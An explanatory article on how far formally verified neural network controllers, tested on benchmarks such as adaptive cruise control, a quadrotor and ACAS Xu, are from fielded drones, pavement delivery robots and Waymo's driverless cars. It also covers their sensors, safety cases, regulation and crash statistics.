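# How far verified learned controllers are from fielded drones, delivery robots and automated vehicles

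## What is proved when a learned controller is verified

A learned controller is a neural network that turns measurements into control commands such as steering, thrust or braking. Engineers train these networks by trial and error to improve a score, or by having them imitate an existing controller, and have used them to race drones, steady walking robots and steer cars. A trained network is a long list of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what the robot will do in a situation that wasn't tested. No set of tests covers every situation, so engineers try to cover the rest with mathematical proof, which is called formal verification. They first used it on digital circuits and software, writing down what a design must do and then proving that it always does it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys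 its spread to learned robot controllers.

Such proofs now exist for models of cars, aircraft, pendulums and small quadrotors, and a computer finds most of them within seconds or minutes. Each proof is about a set of equations, but the drones, delivery robots and automated vehicles in service have cameras, worn tyres and other road users around them. How far the proofs are from covering those machines depends on the assumptions each proof requires.

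### The control loop

A robot with a learned controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, the network computes a command from the measurements, and actuators (motors, brakes, rudders) carry out the command. The physical machine, which control engineers call the plant, then moves into a new state, and the sensors measure again. The network usually runs at fixed intervals, and the actuators hold each command until the next one arrives.

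The state is the list of quantities, such as position, speed and angle, that a model needs to describe the system at one instant. If x is the state, π is the network and f is the physics over one interval, the next state is f(x, π(x)). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) abbreviates this to a single closed-loop map, g(x). Closed-loop verification is a proof about g applied repeatedly, while open-loop verification is a proof about one execution of π alone.

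Open-loop verification is the more mature of the two. It has its own yearly competition, VNN-COMP, and its tools can handle much larger networks. But an open-loop result establishes little about how a robot will behave, as ACAS Xu shows. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its designers proposed compressing its huge table of rules into 45 small networks. Those networks became a popular test case among verification researchers, who mostly checked properties such as whether the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proving such a property doesn't show that the turn prevents a collision, which depends on how quickly the aircraft turns and on what the networks command in the seconds that follow.

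Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft they control. They made the problem as easy as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, instant response to every command and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

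Random testing would have made the flaw appear limited to lower speeds. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million encounters in which the two aircraft were converging in altitude. In the few unsafe encounters, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but their search had found a case at 964 feet per second.

### Reachable sets and the three verdicts

A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state, but a proof has to cover an initial set of infinitely many starting states, so verification tools compute with whole sets. The reachable set is every state that the modelled system can enter from the initial set within the time horizon, the span of time that the proof covers. Computing this set exactly is generally infeasible for nonlinear physics and a neural network, so tools compute an over-approximation. This is a larger set with a simpler shape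 that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set, and it usually also contains some states that the modelled system can never enter from the initial set within the time horizon.

A method is sound if that containment never fails. If a sound method's over-approximation stays clear of the unsafe states at every moment up to the horizon, so does every trajectory inside it. The scoring rules of VNN-COMP suggest how seriously the field takes soundness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points, a missing answer earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

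The computation usually alternates between two steps, as in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). The tool first bounds every command the network could issue from the current set of states. It then uses the equations of motion to bound the states the system could reach after one control interval, with the command held constant, and repeats both steps from this new set.

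Errors build up from step to step, and they can grow quickly even in a toy example. Let the state be a number x between 0 and 1, and let the controller subtract half of x at each step, so that the true interval halves every time. Suppose a tool bounds the command separately, between 0 and 0.5, without tracking its dependence on x. Subtracting any command in that range from any x between 0 and 1 gives an interval from −0.5 to 1, which is wider than the original. After ten such steps, the computed interval is about 58 wide, while the true one is less than 0.001 wide. The error comes from losing the link between state and command, since the bound on the controller's output is exact at every step. Much of the work on closed-loop tools goes into preserving that link without too much computation.

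A tool returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the over-approximation met the specification. "Falsified" means the tool found a starting state whose trajectory violates the specification. "Unknown" means the tool could not decide, either because its over-approximation overlapped the unsafe states or because it ran out of time. The overlap may contain only states that cannot occur, so *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out that an inconclusive result does not imply that the system is unsafe. In 2026, the tool JuliaReach returned "unknown" on a model quadrotor that behaved correctly in simulation, and two other tools proved that it met the same specification.

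A closed-loop proof covers every trajectory of the model that starts in the initial set. Two other kinds of assurance are often called "safety guarantees" too. A statistical guarantee uses a sample of runs to bound the probability of failure with a stated confidence. A run-time check accepts, alters or rejects each command while the robot operates, whether or not the network itself has been verified.

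### One theorem: the car that keeps its distance

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, is the standard place to see what closed-loop tools can do. Its category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026, with four tools tested on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition as friendly and does not rank the entrants. Participants agree on the problems in an open forum, tune their tools to them, and submit the tools as software packages that run on one shared server, so that run times are comparable and others can repeat the results.

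Adaptive cruise control is among the easiest of the 12 benchmarks and the closest to a product that people can buy. One car follows another, and the state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each. The controller is a neural network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed, and it returns an acceleration command. The claim is that when the lead car suddenly brakes, the following car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. The benchmark defines a safe distance as 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which is a stricter requirement than avoiding a collision.

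In the initial set, the lead car is between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the follower between 10 and 11, so the starting gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The follower drives at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, about 108 kilometres per hour. At 30 metres per second the safe distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres, so even the smallest starting gap exceeds it by about 27 metres.

All four tools proved the claim. Akinwande and colleagues simplified the claim by replacing the continuous motion with steps of 0.1 seconds, then ran three of the four tools on it along with their own, CLIPPER. They used a different computer, so the times in the two columns below are not directly comparable.

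| Tool | Seconds in 2026, continuous motion (Sasaki and colleagues) | Seconds, motion in 0.1 s jumps (Akinwande and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.176 | 60.4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.920 | inconclusive |
| JuliaReach | 0.492 | not run |
| immrax | 0.120 | 10.0 |
| CLIPPER | not entered | 0.5 |

immrax recorded the fastest time in the competition, but it proved a slightly different theorem, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, because the tool does not yet support updates at fixed intervals. CROWN-Reach's failure in the second column is another "unknown", on a claim that three other tools in that column proved. Akinwande and colleagues had to alter CROWN-Reach's source code to run the test because it has no mode for motion in jumps.

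The theorem proves less about the network's driving than one might expect, as a hand calculation from the benchmark's equations shows. The lead car's braking command is a mild 2 metres per second squared, which slows it from 32 to about 23 metres per second in 5 seconds. If the follower began from the worst start and simply held 30.2 metres per second, it would still be about 67 metres behind after 5 seconds, and the required distance is 52. It would first break the rule at about 6.6 seconds and would reach the lead car only after about 10. So the theorem does not show that the network brakes for the car in front. It does rule out a network that speeds up at the wrong moment, since a steady acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared from the same start would break the rule within the 5 seconds. This guarantee is useful for a black box and holds for every start in the set, but it is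 modest for a cruise control.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof is conclusive for the equations, but it applies to a car only if several assumptions built into those equations hold for the car.

The network receives the true distance and speeds rather than noisy radar or camera readings, and nothing in the control loop has to identify the object ahead as a car. The road is straight and flat, since each car's position is a single number and no term represents slope. There is only one other car, which stays in its lane and brakes in one prescribed way. The theorem does not cover harder braking or a third car cutting in.

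The equations also have to be right. In the model, the car's acceleration lags the command by about half a second, air drag has a fixed coefficient, and tyre grip doesn't limit braking. Akinwande and colleagues, in their restatement, explicitly set the allowance for disturbances to zero in all six dimensions. A real car's behaviour differs slightly from the model on a dry road and much more on ice.

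Small changes to a model can change the verification result. On another 2026 benchmark, the controller has half a second to bring a tilted pendulum to within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. Three tools verified this claim for a sampled control loop, while immrax falsified it for a network that updates continuously. Both results can be correct because they concern different equations. Physical systems also differ from their models in ways that no one wrote down. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. The arm appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed showed where the hardware fell short.

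Each of these assumptions turns into a question that one can put to any verified controller, and the answers measure its distance from a machine in service:

1. How many states does the model have, and how large is the network? Here there are six states and 100 neurons.
2. How long does the guarantee last? Here it lasts 5 seconds, or 50 decisions of the network. A computation of reachable sets always stops at some finite horizon, and going beyond it takes a further argument, for instance that the system can never leave a certain set once inside, which is the route that *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) takes.
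3. What sensing does the proof include? Here it includes none, and the network receives the true values.
4. What surroundings does it allow, and what does it promise in them? Here it allows one car braking in one way on an empty straight road, and promises a minimum distance.
5. Does the model match the machine? The benchmark leaves this open, because it has no physical car to match.

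## What fielded drones, delivery robots and automated vehicles run, and on what evidence

The companies that run robots in public places describe them in blog posts, safety pages and running totals of miles or deliveries. These sources don't provide equations with an initial set, so the answers to the five questions are vaguer here than for the cruise control benchmark. The number of states, for example, may not mean much for a car whose network learned how to represent a street scene. But the companies do disclose what sensors their robots use, roughly where they go and how people supervise them, and outsiders have checked the crash record of one fleet of cars.

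### Drones

Delivery drones fly mostly through nearly empty air. Zipline began delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, using small fixed-wing aircraft that launch from a catapult and drop packages by parachute. Its newer aircraft hovers well above the customer's garden and lowers a pod on a cable, which keeps the propellers away from people, dogs and trees. Zipline says it had made more than two million deliveries by January 2026. Alphabet's Wing also lowers parcels on a line, and its aircraft cruise at a little over 100 kilometres per hour.

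A planned route, satellite positioning and a conventional autopilot can cover most of such a flight. Learning is more useful for judgments such as whether a delivery spot is clear. Zipline's drones also carry microphones to detect other aircraft. Neither company publishes enough to tell whether a neural network issues any of the commands that keep the aircraft in the air.

Skydio has a harder perception problem, because its drones have to fly close to the bridges and power lines they inspect. Neural networks estimate the distance to obstacles using images from cameras facing in all directions, and the software steers around any obstacles detected. The X10 model can fly at up to about 70 kilometres per hour. People on the ground supervise the drones of all three companies, and at Zipline and Wing one person can oversee several aircraft at once.

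### Pavement robots

Starship's delivery robots are knee-high, six-wheeled boxes that travel at walking pace, about 6 kilometres per hour, mostly on university campuses and in residential areas. They sense with cameras, radar and ultrasound. The company reported more than nine million deliveries by late 2025. Serve Robotics runs larger robots in Los Angeles and other American cities. These robots also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and can reach about 18 kilometres per hour. Serve had built more than 2,000 of them by the end of 2025.

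Both companies use neural networks to recognise people, vehicles and kerbs, and have remote staff who help when a robot is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed. The companies say their robots drive themselves nearly all the time, but publish no logs that would let outsiders check how often a person steps in.

Much of the case for deploying pavement robots rests on their low kinetic energy and their ability to stop, rather than on their networks. A 40-kilogram robot at 6 kilometres per hour has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 kilometres per hour has about 190,000. The robot can also stop whenever the situation is unclear, which usually causes only a nuisance. Road crossings are the exception, because the danger there comes from cars and stopping may be the wrong response.

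### Automated vehicles

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars are Level 4 on SAE International's automation scale, which means that under certain conditions they do all the driving without human supervision. The systems widely sold to the public are Level 2 and need an alert driver who is ready to take over.

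Waymo's safety page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million and Los Angeles for 67 million, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. These five areas are part of the service's operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and traffic in which it is meant to work. The cars handle dense city traffic at all hours and follow the speed limit by design, but none of the five areas gets appreciable snow, and the company has few freeway miles so far.

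Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. According to the company's blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, lidar measures the geometry of the scene, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The onboard computer also uses a detailed map, so it can devote its processing to whatever is new or moving.

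Most of what lies between the sensors and the planned path is learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three connected networks:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines the three kinds of sensor data over time and produces a list of objects, along with learned numerical descriptions of them. This is the fast part.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes beside it may be physically clear, and this network can still prompt the car to turn around.
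- A "world decoder" takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory for the car.

A separate layer of software then checks the trajectory before the car follows it.

Waymo first trains networks that are too big to run in a car, so it then trains smaller ones to imitate them. Other robot makers have the same problem. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when large learned models have to run on a robot's own computer. OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that turns images and instructions into robot actions, needs roughly 14 gigabytes of memory, which is about as much as a common embedded computer can spare, or more. Controllers that refine a whole trajectory over many passes often update only once or twice a second, though compression raised one from about 1.5 updates a second to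 more than 60. Grover and colleagues find that designers increasingly separate fast control from slower reasoning, as Waymo has done.

Tesla and the British company Wayve are pursuing a simpler, end-to-end design, in which one network maps raw sensor data to actions. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, an interview with Waymo's head of onboard software, describes Tesla's system as end-to-end and reliant on cameras alone. Tesla used to write its driving software as separate modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said this made debugging much easier but that human values proved very difficult to put into code. It also reports Wayve's argument that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

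Waymo objects that it is hard to see how an end-to-end network reaches a decision. The company says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios points out that this position is also convenient for Waymo, which has the longest head start. But the objection has a solid engineering basis. If one part of the system has to output a list of objects, engineers who know what was in the scene can check that list, whereas a network that outputs only steering and braking has no intermediate output in which to catch an error.

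Waymo's and Wayve's designs may be more alike than their marketing suggests. According to Understanding AI, Waymo also trains its networks together, passing errors in the final decision back through all of them, and Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" that the company says almost nothing about.

Much about Waymo's cars remains private. Neither of the company's two posts gives the size of the onboard networks, the interval between decisions, or the method that turns a trajectory into steering and braking. Understanding AI interviewed Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, but got so little detail on how the system represents objects that it had to guess from an older research paper. In difficult or unusual situations, the car can request information about its surroundings from a human agent. Waymo says an outside audit found this arrangement in line with industry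 practice, but its explanation gives no figure for how often the cars make these requests.

### Simulation and safety cases

Waymo tests new versions of its software in simulation before putting them on the road, and says the system has driven tens of billions of simulated miles. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic, but the other cars then move as they did in the recording, whatever the simulated car does. In a closed-loop simulation, they react to it, so if the software brakes for a car cutting in, the traffic behind has to brake too. Waymo considers closed-loop simulation essential for finding rare failures.

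A Waymo study reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because being sober, attentive and within the speed limit is more or less enough to avoid starting most fatal crashes.

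A simulator is itself a model, and Waymo's is partly learned, since generative networks produce some of its artificial camera and lidar data. A car can do well in simulation and still fail on something the simulator leaves out. Waymo writes in its account of the system that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when they drive alone.

Companies collect such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The main American standard for autonomous products is UL 4600, first published in 2020. It lists what a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't require a particular technology or a minimum number of test miles. A developer could support a claim with either a mathematical proof or test results.

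Waymo's safety case is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company breaks down possible hazards along several dimensions, sets acceptance criteria for each, and compares the evidence with the criteria before it releases a version. It calls this a formal way of explaining its decision, using "formal" to mean orderly and documented rather than formally verified. The quality of such an argument depends on whether the developer identified the right hazards and set the right acceptance criteria. Waymo's safety page describes the procedure but doesn't give the thresholds.

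### What regulators require

American drone rules are about to change. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current rules, Part 107, bar most commercial drones from flying beyond the pilot's line of sight without an individual waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a chain of observers must keep the aircraft in view for the whole flight. Drone delivery would make little sense under these rules, and the large operators work under special permissions. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists approvals for routine flights beyond line of sight among the agency's main achievements.

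The FAA's proposed Part 108 rules would make such flights routine. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the proposal as performance-based and a move away from the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions. Performance-based rules set what an operation has to achieve and largely leave the method to the operator. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and by law must issue the final version within 16 months, by 7 December 2026. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the text had been with the White House's regulatory reviewers since July.

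The most disputed part of the proposal would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone, with exceptions near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The proposal shifts part of the work of avoiding collisions from the drone to other aircraft. A drone can receive a broadcast position much more easily than it can spot a small aeroplane with a camera or a microphone, but this works only if the other aircraft carries a working transmitter or its pilot sees the drone in time.

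In its 2024 guidance, the European aviation safety agency, EASA, asks developers of machine learning systems to document their training data, show how a trained model generalises, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. It lists formal methods as one possible way to do this last check. Such a proof would be open-loop, because it would cover only the network. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

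Cars undergo no comparable examination in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Since 2021, a standing order has also required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. States may add their own conditions, and California has long required permits and crash reports. Pavement robots are regulated mostly by states and cities, which tend to limit the robots' weight and speed.

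Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021. The approving authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation that covers automated driving in general and relies on a safety case and an audit of how the company manages safety.

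None of these rules and approvals requires a closed-loop proof about a neural network, and nothing the operators have published suggests that a regulator has asked for one. Regulators want evidence of good results or of a careful process, and they largely let the applicant choose which evidence to provide.

### What a clean record proves

The most persuasive evidence for a driverless fleet is a long record with few accidents. How much it proves is a matter of arithmetic.

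Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a single death. If deaths occur independently and at a constant average rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in N miles is e^(−λN). The higher the rate, the less likely the clean record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and λ ≈ 3/N.

At any higher rate, the fleet would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one death. This is the rule of three, a simple example of a statistical guarantee.

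If a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 3 divided by 200 million, or 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. That is higher than the rate on American roads, which NHTSA put at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 (*Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, 2026) and 1.02 for the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). So this record would not show, at 95% confidence, that the fleet was safer than ordinary traffic. A fleet exactly as deadly as ordinary traffic in early 2026 would average about two deaths over that distance, and about one time in eight it would have none.

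The fleet would need about 294 million miles without a death to lower the bound to 1.02. At 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo reported with its data to the end of 2025, that would take about 17 months. A single death would raise the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N and increase the required distance to about 465 million miles.

These figures illustrate the rule and are not Waymo's record. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads and counts people killed, while studies of automated fleets usually count crashes or crashed vehicles. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the rate is constant. A fleet's rate may change when it updates its software or moves to a snowy city, and its earlier miles are then weaker evidence about its later ones.

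Injuries are far more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to detect a difference in injury rates between automated vehicles and human drivers. Waymo estimates that human-driven vehicles in the areas where it operates are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.01 deaths per million miles nationally. Waymo therefore publishes comparisons for injuries and airbag deployments, and says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone.

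### Waymo's crash record and its critics

The latest comparison covers the 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. In the table below, the counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the rest are Waymo's own figures.

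| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
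| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. They are smallest for rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. An automated car has limited ways to prevent another driver from hitting it.

A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, so it helps to compare it with an independent one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed the crash reports that automated vehicle companies filed from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records, and then incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes. The researchers used the description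 of each crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. By city, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may partly reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

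The main criticism is that comparing the cars with human drivers sets too low a standard, or a "way too low" bar, as Streetsblog USA put it in a headline. The average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Beating it shows that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but not that the cars drive as well as a careful, sober person or as well as a machine reasonably could. Waymo replies that the average is the status quo, and that unimpaired drivers' crash rate is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they cover. It does use a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver when it tests collision avoidance before release. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in recent car models. Those drivers are a somewhat higher standard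 than the average, but still some way below a careful driver.

Other objections are narrower. Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limitations that the IIHS researchers acknowledged. Empty driving cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did. The absence of freeways is a stronger objection. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and Waymo's cars did not use them during the period that IIHS studied. The figure for serious injuries also has a limitation, since Waymo classifies those crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time.

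Crash rates cannot be calculated for other fleets. Companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage voluntarily. For the others, the institute could only count crashes serious enough to report to the police, which included 50 by Cruise vehicles and 10 by Zoox vehicles.

Waymo also pools the miles of many software and hardware versions when it calculates its crash rate, because dividing them would leave too few for each version. This is normal in vehicle safety research, and recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. But the crash rate is still an average over every version since the service began. When a new version goes on the road, the evidence for it is its simulation results and its safety case.

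## State dimension and controller size

A closed-loop proof could in principle cover a new version of a robot's software before the robot drives with it. The cruise control theorem is such a proof for a model with six state variables and a network of 100 neurons. Most useful robots need more state variables and more neurons, and each limits verification tools for a different reason.

### Why cost grows with dimension

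The most direct way to analyse a system is to divide its state space into small cells and work out where the system can go from each one. With n states and k parts on every axis, there are k^n cells. Engineers call this exponential growth in n the curse of dimensionality. At 100 parts per axis, a pendulum with two states has 10,000 cells, the six-state cruise control has 10^12, and a drone with twelve states has 10^24. A computer that handled a billion cells a second would finish the pendulum almost instantly, the cruise control in about 17 minutes, and the drone in about 32 million years.

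Some methods use a grid anyway. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, for example, computes a value at every grid point and can work backwards from the unsafe states to find the starting states that lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with methods that carry a set of states forward in time, which cope better with many state variables but are poorly suited to working backwards. All four tools in the 2026 competition carry sets forward.

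### Shapes instead of cells

The simplest shape that can contain a set of states is a box. For twelve state variables, it takes only 24 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each. But a box loses the dependence between variables, as in the earlier example of a controller that halves its state.

A polynomial zonotope, the shape that CORA uses, can keep the dependence between state and command because it describes both with shared variables that range from −1 to 1. In the halving example, one variable α gives the state as 0.5 + 0.5α and the command as 0.25 + 0.25α. Subtracting the command from the state leaves 0.25 + 0.25α, which runs from 0 to 0.5. This is the exact interval, whereas boxes gave −0.5 to 1. With more variables, and with products and powers of them, the shape can be slanted or curved.

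*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains why polynomial zonotopes still lose some precision. Sums and products of polynomials are polynomials, so a tool can compute them exactly. But many controllers use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that no polynomial zonotope of any degree can match exactly. The tool has to substitute a polynomial and add a bound on the error, which enters the shape as a new variable with no link to the others. These variables accumulate with each step. To keep the computation manageable, the tool merges some of them, which discards more of the dependence between variables.

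CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the robot's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds the error. A polynomial of order 3 has up to 84 terms in six variables and 455 in twelve. At order 5, the counts are 462 and 6,188. The number of terms grows far more slowly than the number of cells in a grid, but the computation adds up over many steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reduces it by keeping only the constant and linear terms, plus an optional group of terms that also involve time. A twelve-state model then needs a table of 156 linear coefficients, which graphics processors can handle efficiently. The paper reports evaluations with up to 72 dimensions. The interval must cover any curvature the remaining terms leave out, so it widens when the motion is strongly nonlinear.

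CROWN-Reach and immrax bound the network itself using linear bound propagation, which encloses each output between two linear functions of the input. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the input is certain to be positive, the neuron is linear and bounding it adds no error. If the input can be anything from −1 to 1, the tightest straight line above the neuron's output gives 0.5 at an input of zero, where the true output is 0. The method needs little more than matrix multiplication, so it scales to very large networks, but these gaps accumulate from layer to layer. Li and colleagues apply the method to the whole closed-loop map, including the physics, and repeat it for each time step.

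All of these shapes fit best when the set is small. A Taylor polynomial is accurate near the centre of a set but can be useless towards the edge. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. A Taylor polynomial of degree 10 produces an enclosure 30 million times as wide as the true one, and a higher degree makes it worse because the series converges only within 0.2 of the centre. Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted to the whole interval, produce an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true one. In Xie and Alanwar's closed-loop tests, switching to Chebyshev polynomials turned some "unknown" verdicts into proofs, though it makes no difference when the equations of motion are polynomials.

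The usual remedy for a set that is too wide is to split it and analyse the pieces separately. This brings back the exponential growth, since halving every axis of a twelve-state set gives 4,096 pieces. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) computed reachable sets for a quadrotor model with only six states, linear motion and a network of 64 hidden neurons. One second of flight took about 120,000 pieces (called branches in the paper), and a ten times finer tolerance took about 435,000. An earlier method needed 908,000 and 1.6 million for the same two tolerances.

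### The twelve-state quadrotor

Two of the competition's 12 benchmarks have twelve states, and the other ten have between two and six. One of the two is a 1.4-kilogram quadrotor, whose states are its position and velocity along three axes, its roll, pitch and yaw angles, and its rotation rates. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons sets the thrust and the roll and pitch torques, while the yaw torque stays at zero.

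The drone starts with each position coordinate within 0.4 metres of zero, each velocity coordinate within 0.4 metres per second of zero, and all angles and rotation rates at exactly zero. The claim is that within 5 seconds it reaches an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stays there. The claim does not limit horizontal drift.

Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces by dividing each position axis into eight parts and one velocity axis into two. This took 3,466 seconds, even though it processed the pieces in parallel. immrax has no reported result.

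JuliaReach returned "unknown" on the full problem. It succeeded only when the starting ranges were cut from ±0.4 to ±0.004, and that run took about 10 seconds. Making all six ranges 100 times narrower shrinks the volume of the starting set by a factor of 10^12, so covering the original set would take a trillion such runs, or more than 300,000 years if they ran one after another.

CORA proved the theorem in half a minute, while JuliaReach could not prove it. The number of states cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both tools. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the physics. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physics and plain zonotopes for the network, and in this run it kept only first-order terms in the state. The loss of dependence between the two parts is a likely cause of the failure, although the competition was not designed to isolate its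 effect.

### The airplane that failed

The other twelve-state benchmark is a simplified airplane. Its network has hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 neurons, takes all twelve states as input and outputs three forces and three turning moments. For 2 seconds, the airplane must stay within 1 unit sideways of its starting line and keep its three angles within 1 radian. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took between 2 and 7 seconds to show that the airplane can violate these limits.

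JuliaReach started the airplane from the highest value in every range, and the airplane broke the sideways limit within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. This start is demanding because the benchmark's equations give an initial sideways speed of about 1.27 units per second, which would carry the airplane past the limit in about 0.8 seconds unless the controller countered the drift.

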